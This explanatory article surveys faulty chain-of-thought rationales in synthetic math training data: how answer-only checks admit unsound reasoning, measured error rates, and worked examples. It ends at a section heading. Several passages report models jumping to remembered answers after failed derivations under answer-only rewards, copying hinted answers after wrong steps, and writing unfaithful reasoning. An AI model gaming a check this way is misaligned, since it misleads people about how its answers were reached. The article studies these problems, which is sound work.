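# Faulty Chain-of-Thought Rationales in Synthetic Math Data: How Common They Are, How They Are Found, and What Training on Them Does

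## Rationales, synthetic math data and the ways a rationale can be wrong

A rationale, also called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is the step-by-step solution that a language model writes before its final answer. It may be three lines long for a school exercise, but a current model may write tens of thousands of tokens (words and word fragments) for a competition problem. People seldom write out solutions at that length, so developers have one model, the teacher, write rationales for many problems and then train another model, the student, on them. Such collections of rationales are usually called synthetic math data.

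Some of these rationales contradict themselves, some contain a step that does not follow from anything before it, and some end in the wrong answer. Developers usually filter them with an answer check, which compares only the final answer, not the steps, with a reference. A rationale with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer therefore passes, and the student trains on the faulty reasoning too.

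### How developers build a synthetic math dataset

The first step is to collect problems. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe how they built OpenMathReasoning, a public dataset from the chip maker Nvidia. They started with 620,000 forum discussions on Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They used a language model to extract the problems, discarded multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and reworded proof tasks as questions with a definite answer. After they also removed problems that closely resembled those in public tests, 540,000 remained.

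Other developers generate their problems. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes datasets made by rewriting a small set of seed problems. The smallest set had about seven problems, each rewritten 999 times. That is 0.1 percent of the training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then solved the rewrites. Student models seem to learn about as well from generated questions as from human-written ones. *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 sources of math questions. Students trained on the best generated source averaged 58.8 on math tests, and those trained on the best human-written source averaged 58.5.

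Next the teacher solves each problem, usually many times. A language model draws each token at random according to computed probabilities, so repeated runs give different rationales, some right and some wrong. Moshkov and colleagues drew up to 32 candidates per problem from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, 5.2 million solutions in total. They then removed every solution that did not reach the expected answer, which left about 3.2 million. A third model judged whether two answers were equivalent, since 1/2 and 0.5 should match.

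This kind of selection is known as rejection sampling. Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CoTranslator*, write it as a formula, here with slightly simpler symbols:

$$P_{\text{kept}}(z \mid q, a) = \frac{P(z \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[F(z) = a]}{Z(q, a)}$$

Here q is the problem, a is the reference answer and z is a complete solution from the teacher. F(z) is the final answer extracted from z, and the bracketed term equals 1 if F(z) matches a and 0 otherwise. Z is the probability that the teacher's final answer matches a, and it only rescales the result. The filter depends on the solution's text only through F(z), so among solutions that end in the right answer, sound and faulty ones stay in the same proportions as the teacher produced them.

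The reference answer used to check a rationale often comes from models too. Of the 540,000 problems in OpenMathReasoning, 260,000 were converted proofs and another 90,000 had no answer that could be found in the forum. For all of these, Moshkov and colleagues took the most common answer among the candidates as correct. So for roughly two thirds of the problems, a "right" answer is one that matches the teacher models' most common answer. For a later Nvidia dataset, *Nemotron-Math*, Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025) generated 16 solutions per problem with the open model gpt-oss-120b and overruled the forum answer whenever none of the 16 agreed with it. On manual inspection, the overruled answers were typically noisy or incomplete. The dataset holds 7.5 million rationales for about 347,000 problems.

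The recipe is still in use. Tang and colleagues worked with Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4, whose rationales come from the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and have passed the same check. *VibeThinker-3B* (2026) discards rationales with evidently invalid steps as well as those with wrong answers. Guha and colleagues left out answer filtering because none of the filters they tried on math data beat a random selection of the same size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports later experiments in which answer verification helped students with 32 billion parameters but hurt those with 7 billion.

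### What the student learns from the text

In the last stage the student learns to reproduce the selected texts token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a single training text, written out token by token, it is:

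$$\text{loss} = -\big[\log p(y_1 \mid q) + \log p(y_2 \mid q, y_1) + \dots + \log p(y_T \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

Here, q is the problem, and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>T</sub> are the tokens of the training text, which consists of the rationale followed by the answer. Each p is the probability the student assigns to the actual next token, given the problem and all earlier tokens. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and training lowers its average over the dataset. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.02 adds about 3.9.

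The training loss gives every token the same weight, whether it belongs to a correct multiplication, a wrong one or the word "therefore". If a rationale of 1,000 tokens precedes an answer of five, the answer supplies only about half a percent of the terms in the sum. In the ideal case of unlimited data and a perfectly flexible student, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If a false step follows a certain kind of opening in one rationale out of twenty, it would then also follow that kind of opening in one out of twenty of the student's own solutions.

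Every token has equal weight in the loss, but less expected tokens produce larger corrections. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that the size of the correction toward a training token is one minus the probability the student assigns to it. Suppose a student assigns a probability of 0.98 to "4" after "2 × 2 =" and 0.01 to "5". Training on the true "4" produces a correction of 0.02, while training on the false "5" produces one of 0.99, about fifty times as large. A false token therefore produces the largest correction when the student was already confident of the true one. Large corrections also let the student learn true steps that are new to it, and the loss does not distinguish these from errors.

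*VCORE* (2025) offers a statistical reason why developers keep such a blunt rule. Uniform weights give an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole population of texts, which makes them the natural default. The drawback is that tokens differ greatly in importance. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests this by swapping single tokens and checking whether the solution is still correct. In its illustration, "determine" can replace "calculate" without harm, but replacing "consider" with "break" leads to a wrong answer.

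Developers can give tokens different weights during training. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), the training texts contain a first attempt, a critique and, where needed, a revision. Tokens of a wrong first attempt get weight zero but stay in the context, so the student learns to produce the correction and not the mistake. This works only if the developer knows which tokens are wrong, and the answer check does not identify them.

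### Four combinations of steps and answer

A step is valid if it follows from the problem statement, accepted mathematics and earlier steps. There are four cases, since a rationale's steps may be all valid or partly faulty, and its final answer may be right or wrong. For example, a problem might read, "Lena buys 2 notebooks at 2 dollars each and a pen for 3 dollars. How much does she pay?" The reference answer is 7.

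| Steps | Answer | Rationale | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | The notebooks cost 2 × 2 = 4 dollars. With the pen that makes 4 + 3 = 7. Answer: 7. | Keeps it |
| Faulty | Right | To get the cost of the notebooks, add their number to the price of one: 2 + 2 = 4. With the pen that makes 4 + 3 = 7. Answer: 7. | Keeps it |
| Valid | Wrong | The notebooks cost 2 × 2 = 4 dollars. With the pen that makes 4 + 3 = 7. Answer: 8. | Discards it |
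| Faulty | Wrong | The notebooks cost 2 dollars. With the pen that makes 2 + 3 = 5. Answer: 5. | Discards it |

The rationale with faulty steps and a right answer is called a false-positive rationale because it passes the answer check despite the error in its argument. Checking its sums with a calculator would not reveal the error, because they are all correct. The mistake is the rule of adding the number of notebooks to the price, which works here only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are equal. For three notebooks at 5 dollars each, the same rule gives 8 dollars instead of 15. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that such solutions are much harder to filter out than badly formatted ones, and leaves them in the dataset.

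Valid steps preserve truth, but a rationale made up of them can still have an answer that is wrong, or be counted as wrong. In the table's example, the last line does not match the sum above it. A rationale can also stop too early, as in "The notebooks cost 2 × 2 = 4 dollars. Answer: 4", where every step is correct but one is missing. Finally, a flawless solution counts as a wrong-answer rationale if the reference answer, extracted from a forum post, was mistaken. Du and colleagues tried to fix this problem with their 16 solutions.

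A rationale with a wrong answer is rarely wrong throughout. In the example with the answer 5, the first statement is false, but the addition that follows is a valid inference from it. Discarding the rationale loses that valid step, while training on all of it also teaches the model the false statement.

A step can be judged on more than its validity. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) also lists coherence, which means that earlier steps supply what the present one needs, and utility, which means that the step helps to reach the correct answer. A step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. In Lena's case, "The pen costs more than a notebook" is valid but does not help to reach the answer.

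### Self-contradiction

Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, use the term self-contradictory reasoning for three types of failure. In Type 1, correct reasoning leads to a wrong answer. In Type 2, wrong reasoning leads to a correct answer. In Type 3, the reasoning contradicts itself. Formally, they set r<sub>i</sub> to 1 if step i is correct and to 0 if it is not, and a to 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer:

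- Type 1: every r<sub>i</sub> = 1, and a = 0.
- Type 2: at least one r<sub>i</sub> = 0, and a = 1.
- Type 3: some step i contradicts some other step j.

Their questions ask whom a pronoun refers to and involve no mathematics, which makes the types easy to see. In a Type 3 example, a cleaner gets mad at a farmer because "she" brought in a lot of dirt. The model first writes that the farmer brought the dirt, then concludes that "she" is the cleaner. In a Type 2 example, an analyst runs into an attendant who keeps raising "his" voice. The model correctly picks the attendant, but its reason is that "his" indicates a male person, which doesn't favor the attendant over the analyst.

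The types overlap. Two steps that contradict each other cannot both be correct, so a Type 3 rationale always has at least one r<sub>i</sub> = 0, and if its answer is right, it is also Type 2. Type 3 therefore adds only contradictory rationales with a wrong answer, which would otherwise count as plain wrong reasoning with a wrong result.

A reader can identify only Type 3 from the text alone, knowing just enough mathematics to see that two statements conflict. To identify Types 1 and 2, the reader has to know the right answer and which steps are correct. Lena's false-positive rationale is Type 2, but none of its lines conflict. It consistently applies a false rule, so calling it self-contradictory stretches the ordinary sense of the word.

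The rationale that computes 7 and then answers 8 can reasonably be counted as a self-contradiction too, because its final answer visibly conflicts with the steps before it. But a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the steps or the answer is wrong. If the steps had wrongly arrived at 8 and the stated answer were 7, the reader would see the same kind of conflict, but the rationale would be Type 2 instead of Type 1.

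### Validity, consistency and faithfulness

Faithfulness is a separate property, which *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) defines as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts it with validity, which concerns whether the text is a sound line of reasoning. A teacher model that has the reference answer in its prompt may copy the number and write a flawless derivation of it, producing a rationale that is valid but unfaithful. If a model adds the number of notebooks to their price, and writes that it does, its rationale is faithful but invalid. The instructions for judges in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) allow for both cases, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) likewise does not require a faithful rationale to be logically correct,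 since the model may itself reason incorrectly. Even a consistent chain may be either genuine stepwise reasoning or an explanation made up afterwards, according to *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), which proposes a stronger test that alters an intermediate step. An inconsistency can still be a clue. Arcuschin and colleagues show OpenAI's GPT-4o setting up the impossible equation y = 2 × y in a problem about bananas, then using y = 2 × 70 a few lines later without mentioning any correction. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers across several datasets and models.

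The SFT loss depends only on the text, so a teacher's unfaithfulness can affect the student only through the rationales it writes. Tang and colleagues give an example of such an effect. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter student separately on rationales written from the question alone and on rationales whose teacher was given the answer and told to conceal it. The student averaged 27.2 percent on six math tests with the first set of rationales and 21.7 percent with the second. Teachers given the answer often mentioned it or used it to skip part of the derivation, so many of their rationales had gaps that a reader could find from the text alone.

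## How faulty rationales pass the answer check

An error in a solution usually carries through to the final answer, so an answer check removes many faulty rationales. How many it misses depends on the kind of question. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own rationales, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. When the model added two numbers digit by digit, a mistake in the working was extremely likely to make the sum wrong. On commonsense questions with five options, a random guess is right about 20 percent of the time, so a rationale can pass however bad its reasoning is. Picking the option closest in meaning to the question raises this to about 30 percent.

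Moshkov and colleagues left out multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which are the easiest to guess correctly. Numbers and formulas are harder to guess, but a faulty rationale can still end in the right answer.

### Six kinds of fault

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such arguments by hand. They had used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model with an answer-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. They then collected 680 of its solutions, four for each of 170 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of fault types, which four doctoral students refined while going through the solutions.

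| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Striking out both 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Several confused steps, then the correct x = 1003 without any derivation | 21 |
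| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which is true of the largest triangle that fits the problem | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finding x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

One solution can have several of these faults. In an example from the study, the task is to find all pairs of functions f and g that satisfy an equation. The model tries two pairs that fail, then writes down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it (a miracle step). It checks this pair only for n = 1 but declares it a solution for every n (an overgeneralization). While arguing that no other pair works, it also computes f(f(n)) as n² instead of n, an error that doesn't affect the answer.

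Neglected preconditions, overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 faults. In these cases the model often makes a true statement, such as that n² + n is always even or that x is not 0, without giving the reason. The step is still invalid, but a student model trained on it learns a true statement without its proof. Much stronger models leave similar gaps. On a problem about the 2023rd row of a number triangle, Gemini 2.5 Pro found that a key quantity had the same value at 21 as at 1, and claimed without proof that the values repeat.

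Numerical coincidences are more harmful as training text, because the method itself is wrong. Some are more likely because many contests ask for m + n when the solution is a fraction m/n, so that every answer is a whole number. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that found a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, and both give an answer of 29.

Two errors can also cancel. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, print two rationales by Google's Gemma 2 27B for the value of

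$$2002 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2001 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2000 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2}(3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2)\dots)\big),$$

which is 4002. Both use an invalid subtraction to conclude that half the total is 1001 + ½ × 2001. This equals 2001.5. One rationale adds correctly, doubles the result and ends at 4003. The other gives the sum as 2001, doubles that and ends at 4002. The answer check discards the rationale with one error and keeps the rationale with two.

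A rationale can pass the answer check even when it openly contradicts itself. In another of their examples, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has to find the integer that a function never outputs. It wrongly lists 0 among the function's values, then writes in the next step that the function never outputs 0, and gives the correct answer, 0.

### A wrong count with the right total

Chandra and colleagues also show Gemma solving a counting problem. A student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The task is to count the possible programs.

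The correct count has three parts:

- With both Algebra and Geometry, one place is left for History, Art or Latin, which gives 3 programs.
- With Algebra but not Geometry, the student picks two of the three other courses, which gives 3 programs.
- With Geometry but not Algebra, there are again 3.

The total is 9. Gemma's rationale starts with the same first part. Its second part is "English, Algebra, and another math course", for which it counts 3 ways to pick the last course. But the only other math course is Geometry, so these are the same three programs again. The third part, with Geometry "and another math course", counts them once more. The rationale therefore counts three programs three times and leaves out the six programs with a single math course. The six extra counts offset the six missing programs, so the total is still 9.

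The cancellation depends on the number of non-math courses. Choosing two of three courses can be done in as many ways as choosing one of three, but this does not hold for other numbers. With four non-math courses, Gemma's method gives 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while the correct total is 4 + 6 + 6 = 16. In general, with m non-math courses:

$$\text{correct total} = m + 2\cdot\frac{m(m-1)}{2} = m^2, \qquad \text{faulty total} = 3m$$

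The two methods give the same answer only when m = 3, apart from the empty case m = 0. A student that learned the faulty method would get every other version of the problem wrong.

Gemma produced a better argument for the same problem, but the answer check discards it. The argument splits the cases correctly but counts 6 ways to choose two of three courses instead of 3, and ends with 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

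### Guesses and remembered answers

To find out where the correct answer after a miracle step comes from, Mang and colleagues tested whether their model could produce it without reasoning. They had the model write only a final answer and used beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs, to collect its 64 leading candidates. The correct answer was among them for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83 percent for problems on which the model had taken a miracle step, compared with 63 percent for problems on which its rationale had another type of fault.

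Mang and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's hit rate. Easy problems don't seem to explain it, because the model succeeded in fewer than 20 percent of single attempts on the competition-level ones, even with written reasoning. Guessing doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In the AIME contest, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4 percent of the time. In OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad problems, answers can be formulas or functions, which random guessing would almost never produce. If guessing were the main cause, Mang and colleagues would expect a much lower hit rate on OlympiadBench, but they found comparable rates.

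They conclude that the model probably remembers many answers from its original training data. When a derivation fails, the model can still give the remembered answer, and a reward based only on the answer reinforces this. They acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

The test does not rule out that the model estimates the answer from the numbers in the problem instead of having memorized it. An answer that the model can estimate would also appear among the 64 candidates and be easy to jump to. For an AIME problem with the answer 809, the candidates included 506, 1012 and 1518, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of 2024, the year of the contest. Contest problems often use the year as a number, so these candidates look more like quick estimates than memorized answers. Problems written after the model's training would help to separate the two explanations, since the model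 could not have memorized their answers.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

Sometimes the developer supplies the answer on purpose. A model that trains only on problems it can already solve gets no examples of the others. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a technique that they named rationalization:

1. The model tries to solve each problem.
2. If its answer is wrong, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
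3. If the new rationale ends in the correct answer, it joins the training data.
4. The developer removes the hint from the prompt, so the training example looks as if the model had found the solution unaided.

On the five-option questions, rationalization added rationales for 8.5 percent of the training set, and accuracy rose from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, it added rationales for only 0.5 percent, and accuracy rose from 10.1 to 10.7 percent. So rationalization can be useful, but it weakens the answer check. The check separates good rationales from bad ones only because bad arguments tend to lead to wrong answers, and a model that has the answer in its prompt can copy it after any argument.

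Zelikman and colleagues saw faulty rationales pass the answer check when they included examples with hints in the training data. One question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer marked correct was "train station". The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station." They called this "hint short-cutting".

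In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) measured how much hints increase the number of accepted solutions. With eight attempts per problem, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached the correct answer on 53 to 80 percent of the training problems. When the models could also see the answers to the problems they found difficult, this rose to between 98 and 99.5 percent. Without hints, allowing up to 128 extra attempts at the difficult problems raised it to only 81 to 92 percent. The hints therefore produced accepted rationales for many problems that the models had failed to solve in many attempts without them.

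Ding and colleagues describe two kinds of fault in these rationales. In the first, the model skips steps, which happened more often when the hint was a full reference solution. In one problem, Kathryn earns 5,000 dollars and the task is to find what remains after rent, food and travel. The reference solution calculates her food and travel costs and her share of the rent, and adds them to get 3,000. The model's version just subtracts 3,000 dollars of expenses from 5,000. Both numbers are correct, but it doesn't show where the 3,000 came from. In the second, which they call spurious correctness, the model generates wrong steps and then copies the right answer. This happened mainly when the hint was the answer alone.

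Developers have also applied the method on a large scale outside mathematics. To create *The CoT Collection* (2023), a dataset of 1.84 million rationales, Kim, Joo and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex each answer before it wrote the rationale. They found this order crucial for quality, probably because the model no longer had to solve the task itself. The arithmetic rationales were still often poor. Kim and colleagues removed rationales that did not contain the answer, were too long, or repeated themselves or earlier ones, but none of these filters checks the steps. One published sample explains what a triple loop is and ends, "Since this is what A means, D should be chosen as the correct answer." The correct option was D, so this rationale would pass the filter that checks for the answer.

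These are older models, but the problem persists in newer ones. Tang and colleagues found gaps in such rationales in 2026.

### The share of faulty rationales among those accepted

A short calculation shows how these routes affect a dataset. Let p be the probability that the teacher writes a sound solution to a given problem, and let g be the probability that an unsound solution still ends in the reference answer. Assume for now that every sound solution passes. Out of all solutions, a fraction p is sound and passes, and a fraction (1 − p)g is unsound and passes. The share of faulty rationales among those accepted is therefore:

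$$\text{share} = \frac{(1-p)\,g}{p + (1-p)\,g}$$

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| Problem | p | g | Faulty share of accepted rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Hard, answer difficult to hit by accident | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Hard, answer easier to hit by accident | 0.30 | 0.20 | 32% |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 49% |

In the third row, for example, 1,000 attempts give 300 sound solutions and 700 unsound ones. A fifth of the unsound ones (140) reach the right answer, so 140 of the 440 accepted rationales are faulty.

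Faulty rationales make up a larger share of the accepted solutions on hard problems, even if each unsound solution is no more likely to reach the right answer. As p falls, there are fewer sound solutions to accept and more unsound ones that might pass the check. Difficulty may also change g in either direction. A hard problem may have a complicated formula as its answer, which makes accidental hits rare, or it may be a well-known problem whose answer the teacher has memorized, which can make g higher.

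If the teacher cannot solve a problem at all, p is 0 and every accepted rationale is faulty. Such problems can still enter a dataset because developers often let the teacher try many times. If g is only 0.02 and the teacher makes 32 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 percent. More attempts therefore bring in more hard problems, but some of these have only faulty solutions.

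Sampling with more randomness has a similar drawback. Zelikman and colleagues tried it as an alternative to rationalization and found that it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Models trained on the resulting data were consistently worse than models trained without either technique.

### Sound rationales that the check rejects

An answer check can also discard a rationale that has no errors, for example when the reference answer is wrong. A sound rationale reaches the true answer, which does not match the wrong reference. The check then keeps only faulty rationales for that problem, apart from any sound ones that the software misreads.

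The question about Billy comes close to this case. Zelikman and colleagues cite it as one of many ambiguous questions in that dataset, since "airport" seems at least as good an answer as "train station". A rationale that argues for the airport fails the check if it answers "airport" but passes if it answers "train station".

It is hard to tell how common wrong reference answers are. Mang and colleagues removed about 1,000 of 10,000 training problems because Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the reference answer. Some of those answers may have been wrong, but other problems may have been too hard for Gemini. Sometimes the problem is incomplete. Annotators in the same study discarded a question about semicircles "as shown" because the text came without the drawing.

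The answer parser, the software that extracts and compares final answers, can also make mistakes. One reference answer in OlympiadBench is 1/(2n + 2). A parser that compares text character by character would reject the equivalent 1/(2(n + 1)). A parser that takes the last number in the solution would extract 3 from "Answer: 7 dollars for all 3 items". Kim and colleagues' rule that the answer must appear in the rationale has a similar weakness because, as they acknowledge, a rationale without it is not necessarily bad.

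For problems without a reference answer, developers can use the teacher model's most common answer instead, as Moshkov and colleagues did. Zelikman and colleagues had suggested this kind of majority vote in 2022. It works well when correct solutions agree and mistakes scatter over many different answers, but fails when many solutions contain the same mistake.

Suppose a teacher generates 16 solutions to the course problem with four non-math courses. In this invented tally, seven solutions use Gemma's faulty method and give 12, five are sound and give 16, and the other four give four different wrong answers. The vote makes 12 the reference answer, so the filter keeps the seven faulty rationales and discards the five sound ones. A correct answer from a forum would have prevented this. Du and colleagues' rule for overruling the forum would not have applied, since five of the 16 solutions agree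 with that answer. But most problems in OpenMathReasoning had no usable forum answer.

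## How often rationales are faulty

The earlier calculation, which used invented inputs, put the share of faulty rationales between 0.3 and 49 percent. Measured shares cover a similar range, from about 1 percent to just over half of the rationales that reach the right answer. The share depends on how hard the problems are, how capable the model is, what the researchers count as an error, and whether people, language models or software do the checking.

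### Solutions to synthetic problems

The direct way to measure how often a training set's rationales are faulty is to have experts read every step of a random sample. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *MathDebugger*, using solutions generated for the study. Language models rewrote problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and three models with 1.5, 8 and 72 billion parameters solved the new problems. Thirty graduate annotators and ten reviewers checked the results, with two annotators working independently on each item.

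Errors appeared in 163 of 800 solutions to the problems derived from GSM8K (20.4 percent) and in 447 of 1,200 solutions to those derived from MATH (37.3 percent). About half of the 610 faulty solutions had logical errors, 38 percent had calculation errors and 10 percent had errors of expression.

These rates describe data before filtering, so they include solutions with wrong final answers, many of which an answer check would remove. But the sample is cleaner than raw synthetic data in some respects, because Liang and colleagues dropped faulty questions and solutions with more than one type of error. The benchmark contains 2,000 faulty questions, but this number doesn't show how common such questions are, because the models wrote most of the benchmark's errors on request.

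Annotating this carefully took two months and cost about 50,000 dollars, which is more than 8 dollars each even if the sum covered all 6,000 questions and solutions. At that price, reading all 3.2 million rationales in OpenMathReasoning would cost over 26 million dollars, and probably much more because they are longer. Estimating the rate of faulty rationales takes far less work, since a random sample of 1,000 would give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

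Other studies have measured how often solutions to benchmark problems are faulty, instead of sampling a published training set. Their rates apply to a training set only to the extent that its problems, teacher model and filter resemble those in the study.

### Right answers from the models of 2024

The best-known figures come from *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series solved problems from four test sets, and experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first faulty step, if any, in each solution. The experts counted as faults wrong calculations, invalid deductions, unwarranted assumptions, misunderstood concepts, and any missing condition or justification that affected the solution's validity.

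| Test set | Right-answer solutions | With a faulty step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. This affects the benchmark's overall share of faulty solutions, but not the shares in the table, which cover only solutions with right answers. About 65 percent of the benchmark's 3,400 solutions have an error, mainly because half have a wrong answer, so this figure is not the models' error rate.

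The team also avoided drawing too many solutions from the strongest or the weakest models. Strong models would contribute more to an ordinary collection of right answers. Reweighting the twelve models would probably change little, because none had a notably higher error rate than the others. All of them made more errors on the harder test sets.

Disagreement among the experts may have had a larger effect. Each solution went to three experts, and to a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. The team discarded a solution if no three experts chose the same label, which removed about 30 percent of all solutions. Experts agreed less often on faulty solutions because they had to name the same step. For Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80 percent of the sound solutions that stayed in the benchmark, but on 48 percent of the faulty ones. The discarded solutions were therefore probably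 faulty more often than the rest, which would make the published shares of faulty solutions too low.

If the team discarded, say, 30 percent of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the faulty share before discarding could be anywhere from 36 percent (if all the discarded solutions were sound) to 66 percent (if all were faulty). The GSM8K figure is uncertain because it is based on only seven faulty solutions, so chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 2 to 7 percent.

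*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, repeated the measurement with a different sample. The team generated eight solutions per problem with a single model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then picked solutions with right answers at random and checked them by hand. A substantial share had faulty steps, and this share again rose from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. The balancing of the earlier sample across twelve models therefore does not explain the rise with difficulty.

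Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also relied on human readers. To compare rates by difficulty and model type, they generated 256 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score from a reward model, which is trained to rate solutions. For a math-specialized Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning was higher on the harder test sets than on MATH.

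On AIME problems, general-purpose Llama models had much higher rates of faulty rationales than math-specialized Qwen models. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which skipped steps and made logical errors more often. In one solution, the Llama model lists seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carries out none of them before giving the correct answer, 245.

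The rate of faulty rationales also depends on how solutions are selected. Wang and colleagues compared choosing the highest-rated solution with a looser rule that counts a problem as solved if any attempt has the right answer. The looser rule gave many more right answers, but a substantially larger share of them had faulty reasoning. A developer who generates 32 attempts and keeps every solution with the right answer uses a similar rule.

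### What counts as an error

Annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues were allowed to disregard minor errors that did not affect the answer, but such errors are hard to separate from serious ones. One solution by a Qwen model requires the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculates the sum as about 3.318, but it is about 3.847. The whole-number part is 3 either way, yet the study still lists this solution as a false positive.

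Another of its examples reaches the correct answer with no false calculation, but the study counts an unexplained assumption in it as a logical error. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| when ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The model's solution assumes that the polynomial equals 1 at both ends of the interval and −1 at the midpoint, which gives 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. The solution shows that this polynomial stays within the limits, but not that 17 is the largest possible total.

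*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a step is faulty if it commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant science or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. A missing proof or an unsupported but plausible claim is not an error in itself. The solution with the answer 17 would probably pass by this standard, as would many of the unproved but true statements that Mang and colleagues counted as faults. Published rates therefore differ partly because of how studies define a fault, apart from any difference between models.

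### Frontier models on hard physics

Yeadon and colleagues studied physics instead of mathematics, but their models are much newer. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. The prompt asked for numbered steps and a final answer. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who proposed each label.

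The models reached the right answer in 154 solutions, and 24 of these (15.6 percent) contained an error. The errors had very different consequences:

- Eight occurred in an exploratory branch, or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
- Seven concerned supplementary claims.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the requested result.
- Two were substantive failures in the argument for the answer.

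Only 1.3 percent of the right answers therefore rested on a failed argument. In one of these two cases, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is attached. It correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

The sample is small, and the judgments were difficult. Physicists and language models agreed on whether a solution contained an error for 79 percent of the solutions that both had labelled. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 faulty solutions with right answers. Everyone also had the reference answer, which may have made subtle errors behind a right answer easier to miss.

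In the same study, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the answers they could before they measured anything. The rate may be lower in easier collections, where more people have checked the answers.

### Stronger and weaker models on the same puzzles

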